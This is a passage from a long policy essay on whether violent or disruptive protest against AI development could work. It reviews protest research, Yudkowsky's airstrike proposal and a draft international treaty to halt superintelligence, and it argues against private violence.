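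American law protects nearly all of this speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of crime only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Predicting extinction does not advocate a crime, so the dispute is about moral responsibility, where careful wording matters more. Saying that a technology may kill everyone is different from saying that particular engineers deserve to die, which Reichstadter came close to saying in 2024. A speaker can keep making the first claim as long as the evidence supports it, and can add each time that violence is wrong. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky grants that government ultimately rests on force but distinguishes that force from private violence.

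Other researchers put more of the blame on the companies' habit of describing advanced AI as inevitable. A frightened person who believes that nothing can stop a technology will see voting, lobbying and marching against it as pointless, and so loses the main practical reason to stay within the law. Axios similarly suggested that some opponents feel shut out of a conversation between technology executives and politicians. The explanation also fits warnings about extinction, because saying that disaster is certain implies that people are helpless to prevent it. This may be why PauseAI has a rule of "action over doom".

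The evidence for this explanation is no better than for Weiss-Blatt's, since one defendant cannot confirm a theory of radicalization. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, looks instead at how societies treat the complaint. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups like PauseAI, and that people too easily confuse those who want regulation with those who want to destroy technology. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, objected to the way employers were introducing machines. In Lubrano's account, they turned to violence after nobody listened. He advises governments and companies to engage with AI's opponents, because ignoring them feeds resentment. That is sensible, but it would not have been enough in every case. Moreno-Gama had found two groups that wanted to address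 his fear peacefully, and by their accounts he never joined in.

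## Studies of whether violent and disruptive protest works

People in AI safety who oppose violence usually predict that it would backfire, as David Krueger does in *You can't trust violence*. One firebombing that hurt nobody is far too little evidence to test that prediction, but there is much more evidence from other movements. Political scientists have compared hundreds of campaigns from the past century, and psychologists have asked thousands of people how they react to different kinds of protest. Most of this research suggests that peaceful protest works better than violence, but it is less decisive than activists tend to assume, and very little of it concerns AI.

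### Campaigns to overthrow governments

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019), Erica Chenoweth had studied civil wars and revolutions and suspected that only force brought major change, until a workshop prompted the project with Maria Stephan. Stephan and Chenoweth explain the gap mainly by who takes part. A nonviolent campaign can attract a broad public and win over soldiers and officials, while an armed one depends on relatively few people and gives the government an excuse to retaliate.

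The comparison depends on how researchers classify each campaign. Few large movements are entirely peaceful, so a mostly peaceful uprising with some rioting usually counts as nonviolent. In a 2018 study, Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that rioting in dictatorships tended to accompany moves toward democracy. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show whether a movement would do better with no violence at all or with a little. The data also cover only major campaigns, so they leave out peaceful groups that never drew a crowd and small armed groups that the police broke up early.

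Reverse causation is a bigger problem. Movements may turn to violence because nothing else has worked, in which case their poor prospects would cause the violence. Suppose that tactics make no difference, and that campaigns succeed 60% of the time against weak governments and 20% of the time against strong ones. If five in six nonviolent campaigns but only three in twenty violent ones face weak governments, about 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones will succeed. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the real gap even though violence has no effect on success in the example.

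Comparing campaigns that faced similar opposition reduces this problem. Stephan and Chenoweth found that, among campaigns that governments tried to crush, nonviolent ones were six times more likely to succeed than violent ones. Hidden differences between the two groups would have to be very large to explain that gap, although crackdowns vary greatly in severity. Nonviolence has become less reliable. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the previous decade, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

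All of these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. If enough people stop obeying a ruler, nobody is left to carry out the ruler's orders. A campaign to halt AI instead needs a working government to pass and enforce a law. Most of its supporters also don't work for AI companies, so they have no labor to withhold from them.

### Terrorism and policy demands

Terrorist groups make demands of governments that stay in power, which is a little closer to the AI case. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Abrahms (2006) examined all 28 groups on the U.S. State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved three of their 42 announced goals, or 7%. His rules were generous to the groups. He counted partial successes, credited terrorism even when something else might have caused the result, and deducted nothing for backlash. Adding four cases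 of more limited progress raises the rate to only 17%. By comparison, a leading study of economic sanctions, which few people consider a powerful tool, put their success rate at 34%.

Hezbollah had two of the three successes, driving foreign forces out of Lebanon in 1984 and 2000. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which the army retook in 2009. All three concerned territory, and both groups mostly attacked military targets. No group that mainly attacked civilians achieved any of its goals. Five of the goals were to make one country break off relations with another, and all five failed.

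Abrahms thinks that governments infer what a group wants from what it does. If it kills civilians, they conclude that it wants to destroy their society, however modest its written demands, and they refuse to bargain. If a group attacked AI engineers, who are also civilians, to obtain a six-month pause, perhaps nobody would believe that it wanted only a pause.

Robert Pape, a political scientist, had reached a much more favorable estimate in a study of suicide terrorism between 1980 and 2003, which linked six of eleven campaigns to significant policy changes. Abrahms objects that ten of the eleven targeted just three countries, and that Pape counted concessions such as Israel's release of a Hamas leader from prison. They disagree partly about whether a concession counts as success when it falls far short of a larger goal such as a Palestinian state.

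The 7% figure is also biased, because the State Department's list covers only groups that were still active in 2001 or later and so excludes any that had won and laid down their arms by then. It omits Algeria's National Liberation Front, for instance, which used terrorism in the war that drove out France by 1962. Abrahms also deliberately leaves out intermediate goals such as publicity, which he accepts terrorism often achieves. About two years after Palestinian gunmen killed eleven Israelis at the Munich Olympics, for example, the United Nations invited the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to speak. However, publicity is of little use to the movement against superintelligence if it makes people associate the cause with murder.

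### Riots and votes in the 1960s

For a movement that needs legislation, the effect of protest on voters matters more than its record against dictators. Omar Wasow, a political scientist, studied how Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected American presidential elections. Among counties that were at least 90% white, he compared those within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar ones farther away. Nonviolent protest was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for the Democrats, the party then more sympathetic to civil rights, and violent protest with a loss of 2.2 to 5.4 points.

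Protests do not happen in random places, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate their effect. After Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination on April 4, 1968, violent protests broke out in 137 places, most within a week. Rain keeps people indoors and has no obvious connection with how they vote in November, so counties near cities where it rained that week can serve as a control group. Using this method, Wasow estimated that violent protest cut the Democratic vote in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points. Rain earlier or later that April did not predict the vote, as one would expect if the protests caused the change. When Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the runs.

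This study's evidence against violence is better than its evidence for peaceful marches. *Do protests work* (Dickens, 2025), a review of the research, rates the rainfall result on violence as medium quality and the result on nonviolent protest as low. The lower rating reflects the possibility that peaceful protests happened in places that were already becoming more Democratic. The rainfall result is also less precise than it looks, because neighboring counties share weather and a thousand of them therefore provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests.

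Findings about the 1960s riots are also hard to apply to other decades. Ryan Enos, who studies race and voting, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that those riots came near a peak of racial tension and were far more destructive than recent ones. Enos and two colleagues found almost the opposite effect in Los Angeles, where the 1992 riot brought out some new voters and made support for certain education measures more liberal. Perhaps a riot helps its cause where many nearby voters share the rioters' grievance, and hurts it where voters mainly fear disorder. An attack on an AI company would probably hurt its cause, since few people outside the movement share the grievance.

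### Experiments on extreme tactics

Experiments avoid reverse causation because researchers randomly assign which protest each participant learns about. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six such experiments in 2020, on causes including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Some participants learned of moderate protests and others of extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its central cause in five. Participants saw these tactics as immoral, felt less connected to the activists, and then supported them less. The researchers call this the activist's dilemma, because the same tactics can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

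A movement might still gain if its extremists make its moderates look reasonable, which is the favorable version of the radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in the 1980s that donations to moderate civil rights groups had risen as Black militancy grew. But a movement that is becoming popular may attract both donors and militants, and moderates may change their tactics to distance themselves from an unpopular fringe.

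*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the second, participants first read about a group that either marched and held teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and attacked employees' cars. Everyone then read about a moderate climate group that lobbied and held peaceful demonstrations. Reading about the radical version of the first group raised average support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and willingness to act on the moderate group's behalf, such as by signing its petition, from 48.9 to 53.1.

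The moderate group's gain in support was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. It came from the radical group's tactics, since making that group's demands more radical had no such effect. The radical group lost support, and support for climate policy in general did not change. A moderate group that gains members may eventually win more votes in a legislature, but the experiment did not measure that.

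The design also favored a positive result, as Simpson and colleagues acknowledge. People read about the two groups a few minutes apart, which makes the contrast vivid. In real life, months may pass, and people may remember only that "climate activists" attacked something. Opponents can also try to link the two groups, as critics linked PauseAI with the man accused of attacking Altman's home. The experiments also didn't test how people respond to reading about a murder.

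Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests may harm attitudes toward animals in the short term, but that the group's other work suggests the harm does not last. A gain measured minutes after people read a paragraph may fade too.

### Surveys around Just Stop Oil

In November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* uses surveys of 1,415 people, taken before and after the disruption, to look for the flank effect outside the laboratory. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental group, and identified with it more. If there were no real connection, results this strong would occur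 by chance less than 1% of the time.

A bigger concern than chance is that the survey had no control group and coincided with COP27, the United Nations climate summit. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change. The researchers attribute a rise in support for climate policies largely to coverage of the summit. A reader of the study also doubted that 92% of the public had heard of Just Stop Oil, since people like to appear informed.

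Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* found that support for climate policies did not fall across three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, conducted around protests in the spring of 2022. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, which combined surveys with an analysis of news coverage, concluded that the group had won considerable media attention but had limited success beyond that.

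The best test so far is a randomized trial, whose preliminary results Vandeweerdt reports in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The researchers sampled 100 British news articles about disruptive environmental protests, showed each to about 26 people, and compared these 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing. Support for three environmental policies was 3% higher among readers, from a baseline of 47%. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists was 5% lower, from a baseline of 54%. DeWeerdt (2025), in *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests*, describes a similar result from Jarren Nylund and colleagues, who found that disruption raised concern about the climate but turned people against the activists.

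Which effect matters more depends on what a movement needs. Vandeweerdt and her coauthor lean toward the view that policy support matters more. Six of the twelve colleagues they polled agreed, while five thought the question too uncertain to answer. A campaign that wants voters to accept a new law can tolerate being disliked, but PauseAI is still trying to recruit people, so it has more to lose if sympathizers decide they are "not that sort of person".

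Almost all of this work is about roadblocks, paint and similar disruption. It is relevant to a blockade like the one Kaufmyn went to jail for, but it provides no evidence that arson or assault would have the same mild effects.

### Dickens's review and missing studies

Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none, so readers of the literature may overestimate how well protest works. Judging protest by the number of favorable studies makes this problem worse. A critic of Social Change Lab's research, commenting on *Protest movements*, pointed out that if researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would show a significant effect by chance.

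Michael Dickens tried to avoid the problem by setting aside laboratory experiments and ordinary correlations. He kept five natural experiments from the United States, in which something close to chance, usually rain, determined where people protested. He discloses that he donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work.

He concludes with 90% confidence that they do "in certain contexts". He pooled results on nonviolent protest from the 2009 Tea Party rallies, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970, and found an average gain of 1.6 percentage points in votes or, for Earth Day, in a survey measure of support. He excluded a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests because its method failed a basic check: rain also seemed to predict the vote when it fell in six of nine periods before the protests started or when they were not at their height.

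Dickens allowed for unpublished failures by adding one invented study with no effect for each real study. The average gain fell by half, to 0.8 points, and was barely distinguishable from zero. The test is harsh, since nobody knows whether any such unpublished studies exist, but it shows how thin the evidence is. Adding Wasow's result on violent protest to the original pool also made the overall effect uncertain. The violent and nonviolent results differed by more than chance would easily explain, so Dickens thinks it is fair to treat them separately.

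He also checked the confidence levels in an earlier review by Social Change Lab, and broadly agreed with those he could test:

| Claim about protest movements | Social Change Lab's confidence |
|---|---|
| They can have significant short-term effects | Strong |
| They can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe | Strong |
| They can shift votes by 2–5% | Medium |
| They can shift public opinion by up to 10% | Medium |
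| They can influence public debate | Medium |
| They can influence policy | Low |
| They can influence what policymakers believe | Low |
| They can have significant long-term effects on opinion | Low |

Dickens thought a "medium" rating might be fairer for the first two claims. He could not test the claims rated low with his natural experiments, and two of those claims, about policy and policymakers, matter most to a campaign for an AI law. The protests he studied were huge, nationwide and fairly mainstream. He warns that more radical demands might be more likely to backfire, and a worldwide halt to AI development is a radical demand.

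Most studies of policy outcomes are correlational. Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites research by Muñoz and colleagues, who found that American states with more climate protests between 1990 and 2007 had lower carbon emissions, even after allowing for residents' political views. The number of environmental lobbying organizations made no significant difference. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in the result. The correlation may also arise because a growing green movement brings a state both more protests and cleaner power stations.

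### Successes that defenders of violence cite

Some campaigns may differ from the average, and defenders of militant tactics have some good examples. Andreas Malm's *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), which argues for destroying fossil fuel infrastructure but not for hurting people, relies heavily on the British suffragettes. They carried out a campaign of arson and bombing before the First World War, and many British women gained the vote in 1918. But the suffragettes had suspended the campaign in 1914, a much larger law-abiding movement had worked alongside them, and the war changed British politics. Historians still disagree about whether the violence helped. Violence was not essential to winning the vote, since women in New Zealand had won it in 1893 largely through mass petitions.

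Malm also cites the struggle against apartheid in South Africa, where the African National Congress had an armed wing that carried out sabotage. Strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions also weakened the government, so it is very hard to say how much the sabotage added. Black South Africans could not vote, whereas AI protesters in a democracy can, which weakens the comparison both morally and practically.

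The European campaign against genetically modified crops is closer to the AI case, because its supporters wanted to stop a profitable technology. In the late 1990s some of them destroyed test crops, while many others marched, lobbied and boycotted modified food. From 1999 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops. *Go Mobilize* studies these protests as a model for AI campaigners and asks whether protest could bring about an American-led pause within about five years. The European campaign succeeded, and property destruction was part of it, but the public had also just lived through the mad cow disease scandal. Supermarkets had their own reasons to drop a product that shoppers distrusted, whereas AI companies' customers mostly like the product.

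Violence can also work without persuading anyone, by frightening people away from their jobs. Mireille Jacobson and Heather Royer (2011) studied more than 300 acts of extreme violence against American abortion providers between 1973 and 2003. Attacks reduced abortion services where they happened, but the overall effect was much smaller after accounting for women who traveled elsewhere. This fits the replaceability argument, and AI work can move much more easily than patients can.

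### Protest about AI

Research on AI protest has barely begun. Social Change Lab stated in its Manifund proposal for study funding, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that virtually no empirical research existed on how to mobilize people over AI governance. There still seems to be no published experiment on how the public reacts to a blockade of an AI company or an attack on one.

Social Change Lab has since tested which dangers make people willing to act, by randomly assigning 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder new to AI safety, summarizes the results from March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of the harms tested. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. By the end, more than a quarter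 of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The trial compared messages rather than tactics, and a low score does not mean that warnings of extinction are useless. The same post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people, in which such warnings raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. But the ranking helps explain why protests against superintelligence remain small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that a London march by PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, had about 300 people at its peak. That was far more than PauseAI had drawn the previous summer, but tiny compared with the protests in Dickens's review. Such a small campaign may be tempted by tactics that need only a few people, which are also the tactics most likely to put off new recruits.

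Campaigns over AI have won only narrow concessions. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records that in June 2018, after employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew a military AI contract, and then promised not to design AI for weapons. Google dropped that promise in 2025. A cloud contract with the Israeli government, signed after the 2018 protests, barred the companies involved from halting service because of boycott pressure. The government had evidently learned from earlier protests. *Push and Pushback* also notes that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, signed by thousands of people, prompted debate about regulation but did not bring about a pause.

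Cities have gone further than companies in some cases. Waging Nonviolence (2025) credits activists with forcing San Francisco and other cities to ban facial recognition technology after it misidentified Robert Williams, a Black man, and Detroit police wrongly arrested him. That order is wrong for at least San Francisco, which passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before the arrest. Activists did campaign for that ban, which the city council could pass on its own.

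### From national protest to an international agreement

No single country can halt AI development worldwide. The United States and China would both have to agree, probably along with several other countries, and each would need to believe that the others were complying. None of the protest studies measures an outcome like that. American protesters can influence Congress, but Chinese officials don't answer to American voters, and China's government allows little independent protest.

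The European halt on genetically modified crops gave Europeans much of what they wanted, since a country can keep a crop out of its own fields. American farmers went on planting the crops, and the United States and two other countries brought a case at the World Trade Organization, where a panel ruled in 2006 that Europe had delayed its approvals unlawfully. A national ban on superintelligence would protect a country less, because the country would still be exposed to superintelligence built elsewhere.

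Votes are also a poor measure of progress toward a treaty. The natural experiments mostly measured gains for one party. A gain of one or two points can decide a close presidential election, but ratifying a treaty requires two-thirds of the U.S. Senate, which in practice means many senators from both parties. Protest that helped one party while making AI safety look like that party's cause could make a treaty less likely. Violence adds to this danger because it gives the other party's politicians an easy reason to oppose the whole movement.

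The campaign against nuclear weapons is the best precedent for using public pressure to seek an international agreement. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on the arms race, and five years later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner largely credits the peace movement for the change in policy, while others point to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet Union's economic problems. In October 1982 a small Canadian group bombed a factory near Toronto that made parts for American cruise missiles, injuring ten people. The following year, Canada agreed to let the United States test the missile in Canada. A single failure proves little, but the bombers had the same difficulty that an attacker of an AI company would have. Several governments made the decisions they wanted to change, and the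 factory was only one supplier.

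## A treaty backed by military force

A worldwide halt to AI development would need a way to deal with countries that refuse to join or secretly break it. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in TIME magazine that governments should be willing to destroy a forbidden data center by airstrike. Such a strike could kill far more people than a firebomb, and billions if it started a nuclear war. Yet Yudkowsky is also one of the firmest opponents of private violence against AI companies. He holds both positions because he thinks only a law that applies everywhere could prevent superintelligence.

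### The TIME article and its critics

The article responded to the open letter that called for a six-month pause, which Yudkowsky thought far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models), with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower the limit over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips.

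He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, the allies should fear a broken moratorium more than a war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI ranked above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange.

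In his 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky complains that opponents have fabricated quotations in which he calls for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers. "Bombing data centers" could describe one man attacking a single site with a truck bomb while all the others keep running, but Yudkowsky had written about states defending a ban that already existed. He had not proposed using nuclear weapons either. He supports the taboo against using them first, and the risk he had in mind was nuclear retaliation by the country under attack.

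Some of the hostile coverage quoted Yudkowsky correctly. Vice objected that he was asking people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the likelihood that his own plan would cause a nuclear war. He disputes that likelihood, but he did rank extinction above nuclear war as a danger. Some sympathetic readers also thought he wanted nuclear strikes. TIME had given him one day to write the piece, and he later put much effort into explaining it. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that an alliance prepared to attack one that had not signed would be extraordinary. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

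### The argument for a universal law

Yudkowsky wrote the 2026 essay after the firebombing at Altman's home, partly to explain why people who share his fears should not attack anyone. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would let them decide whether to use it. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can make its own rules. But he argues that superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet, so even if data centers were legal only in Iceland, they would be enough to kill everyone. He said this to supporters of an American ban on new data centers when they asked for his opinion, and they later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

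He then argues that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the lab, Google would replace him. If Google's founders shut down its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do when the board fired Altman in 2023. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought. If the person about to make the next discovery died in an accident, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

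In many other campaigns, a small success brings a small part of the benefit. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different, because stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people but only delay everyone's death slightly. The delay would be less than 5%, since research does not speed up in proportion to the number of people doing it.

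Suppose superintelligence is three years away and 5% of the research effort disappears. A permanent loss would delay superintelligence by 58 days if progress were proportional to effort, or by 28 days if progress grew with the square root of effort. If other companies replaced the missing effort after three months, the delay would be only two to five days.

Yudkowsky concludes that a terrible crime wouldn't save the world, so nobody needs to ask whether saving the world would justify one. A parent whose child has cancer cannot cure it by killing puppies, however sure the diagnosis is. He chose this argument because it should persuade people who have stopped listening to moral ones. He also points out that some supporters of faster AI taunt activists for not being violent, which they probably wouldn't do if they expected violence to slow AI down.

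The comparison with puppies makes the case look easier than it is. A commenter on the essay objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, while the head of an AI company has some influence over AI. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to someone who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer. Nuclear plants have a real connection to cancer, but the bomber has badly misjudged how much they matter.

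### What a few days are worth

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks gives a rough idea of the effect of interrupting one company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the AI Futures Project's estimate of a two-to-three-day setback is its model's median result, and probably slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. An attack that also stopped the research would probably set its target back further, but the target's competitors would continue their work.

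Still, a delay of two or three days has some value if delay lowers the risk at all. Amodei argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In the earlier worked example, a year's delay saved 40 million expected lives, so two and a half days would save about 270,000. Even someone who thinks extinction is certain should value the delay, because 8 billion people would each live two and a half days longer, or about 55 million years in total. Futility alone is therefore not a sufficient argument against unlawful force, and the days gained have to be weighed against what the act puts at risk.

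Suppose the United States and China are about to begin a year-long pause, and an attack on an AI company would gain two and a half days but have a 5% chance of wrecking the agreement. The expected loss from that risk is 5% of 365 days, or about 18 days, which leaves a net loss of nearly 16 days. At the same rate as before, that is about 1.7 million expected lives lost, without counting anyone the attack hurts. The attack would gain time on average only if its chance of wrecking the agreement was below about 0.7%, and nobody can estimate the political effects of a crime that precisely.

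The example assumes that the pause would otherwise have happened. If it had only a 10% chance, the expected loss would fall to 1.8 days, which is less than the gain. Someone who has given up on politics will find the argument less convincing. But Yudkowsky wants a halt that could last for decades. If a 20-year halt has a 10% chance of happening, a 5% risk of wrecking it means an expected loss of about 36 days. Even if the halt has only a 1% chance, the expected loss is larger than the gain.

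The chance of an agreement was hard to judge in late 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold talks by November. Less than a week later, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), President Trump turned down calls for cooperation with China and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. The AI Futures Project has published a plan for the two countries to agree on a temporary pause. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

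Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects this. He wants to slow down but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model in their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying delayed it by 37 days. A two-week rule that applies to every new model therefore gains far more time than one six-week interruption, which supports Yudkowsky's preference for rules over isolated acts.

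It counts against his claim that a ban must be universal to accomplish anything. Researchers at his own institute estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. Neither pause would prevent superintelligence permanently, but either would delay it by far more than a few days. If Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two, a partial agreement could remove much of the risk. Yudkowsky and Lifland disagree because they think safety research needs much longer.

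### Force that people can predict and avoid

Yudkowsky acknowledges that his treaty involves violence. He starts the essay with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. He argues that force in a well-run state is different because people can learn the rules and who enforces them, and can stay safe by obeying, even though a bullet makes the same hole whether or not the shooter wears a uniform. Such force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He wants Sam Altman to fear force only from his country, state, county and city, and to know that they will use it against him only if he tries to build a superintelligence.

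Predictability alone does not make force legitimate. A protection racket is also predictable, because the racketeers leave shopkeepers alone if they pay on time. Yudkowsky accepts that laws can be both predictable and unjust, and mentions peasants who must hand over two-thirds of their harvest. An attacker could also announce a clear rule, such as not harming any engineer who resigns.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the state from that attacker by arguing that force should come from a short list of known sources. If anyone who is frightened enough may enforce a rule of their own, an engineer has to satisfy every such person at once, including those who would punish her for slowing AI down, so she cannot be safe however careful she is. This is the unilateralist's curse from the point of view of a possible victim.

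### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the idea into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the draft in November 2025 as an illustration. They admit that no government yet has the will to sign it.

A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. Owners would have to keep chips in a monitored facility if the group was more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research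 into better algorithms and chips.

A country that suspects another member of cheating would first notify that member, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, could then call for an inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The Council would decide on inspections by consensus, so each of the two powers could presumably block an inspection on its own territory. To make up for this, each would run its own intelligence effort.

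The treaty covers the use of force in an article called "Protective Actions". If there is credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence in breach of its rules, a member may take necessary and proportionate action to stop it. Trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council normally come first. After that, a member may use cyberattacks, seize chips, or destroy AI hardware by military force. It must state publicly what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterward and can call for sanctions against a member that abused the article.

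A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Countries that never joined would have no right to own such clusters.

Most treaties leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think a threat deters better when everyone knows its terms, and because written terms make abuse easier to identify. Yudkowsky says he mentioned airstrikes in TIME partly because governments don't enforce some treaties and would have to enforce this one.

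### Last resort

Just-war theory, the tradition of thought about when states may fight, permits force only as a last resort. The draft treaty adopts this rule but lets states skip the earlier steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". People who expect superintelligence soon may regard every situation as time-sensitive. The short deadlines for explanations and inspections are meant to keep the exception from applying to nearly every case. Scher and colleagues hope that countries will wait for a ruling if they can get one within days, but they admit that no treaty can stop a country from acting when it feels threatened.

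The draft justifies early action by the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and a data center is not an armed attack. The American secretary of state Daniel Webster set out a looser standard in the 1840s, when he wrote about a British raid on the steamboat *Caroline*. He accepted self-defense before an attack if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Airstrikes planned years in advance under a treaty fit this standard poorly, just as Stop AI's planned blockade fit the necessity defense poorly.

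The philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a more permissive test in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He would allow a state to strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. A hidden data center would meet the conditions about preparation and waiting. But its builders probably would not intend to injure anyone, and might believe that their AI would be safe. The case is closer to a neighbor storing explosives in a shared building. Most people would let the authorities break down the neighbor's door, but only after asking the neighbor to open it.

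The time available for diplomacy before a strike depends on the violation. A large data center takes many months to build and uses a great deal of electricity, so other countries would usually have time for warnings and sanctions. A forbidden training run on existing chips could finish much sooner. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips so that a country that broke out of the treaty would need a decade or more to catch up. They rejected the idea because it would deprive the world of safe AI services. Keeping the chips, however, leaves less time for diplomacy before a strike.

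### Proportionality and nuclear war

Force must also do less harm than it prevents. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He would have the United States and China explain that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it, but he would accept the risk.

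On a simple count of lives, a strike is proportionate when

*chance that the data center kills everyone × chance that the strike prevents this × 8 billion > chance of nuclear war × deaths in that war.*

Suppose a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war and a 50% chance of ending the danger from the data center. If the war would kill 20 million people, the expected death toll is 1 million, and the strike is worthwhile if the data center has more than a 0.025% chance of killing everyone. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. With that death toll, the strike would risk at least 250 million expected deaths, and it would be worthwhile only if the data center had more than about a 6% chance of killing everyone.

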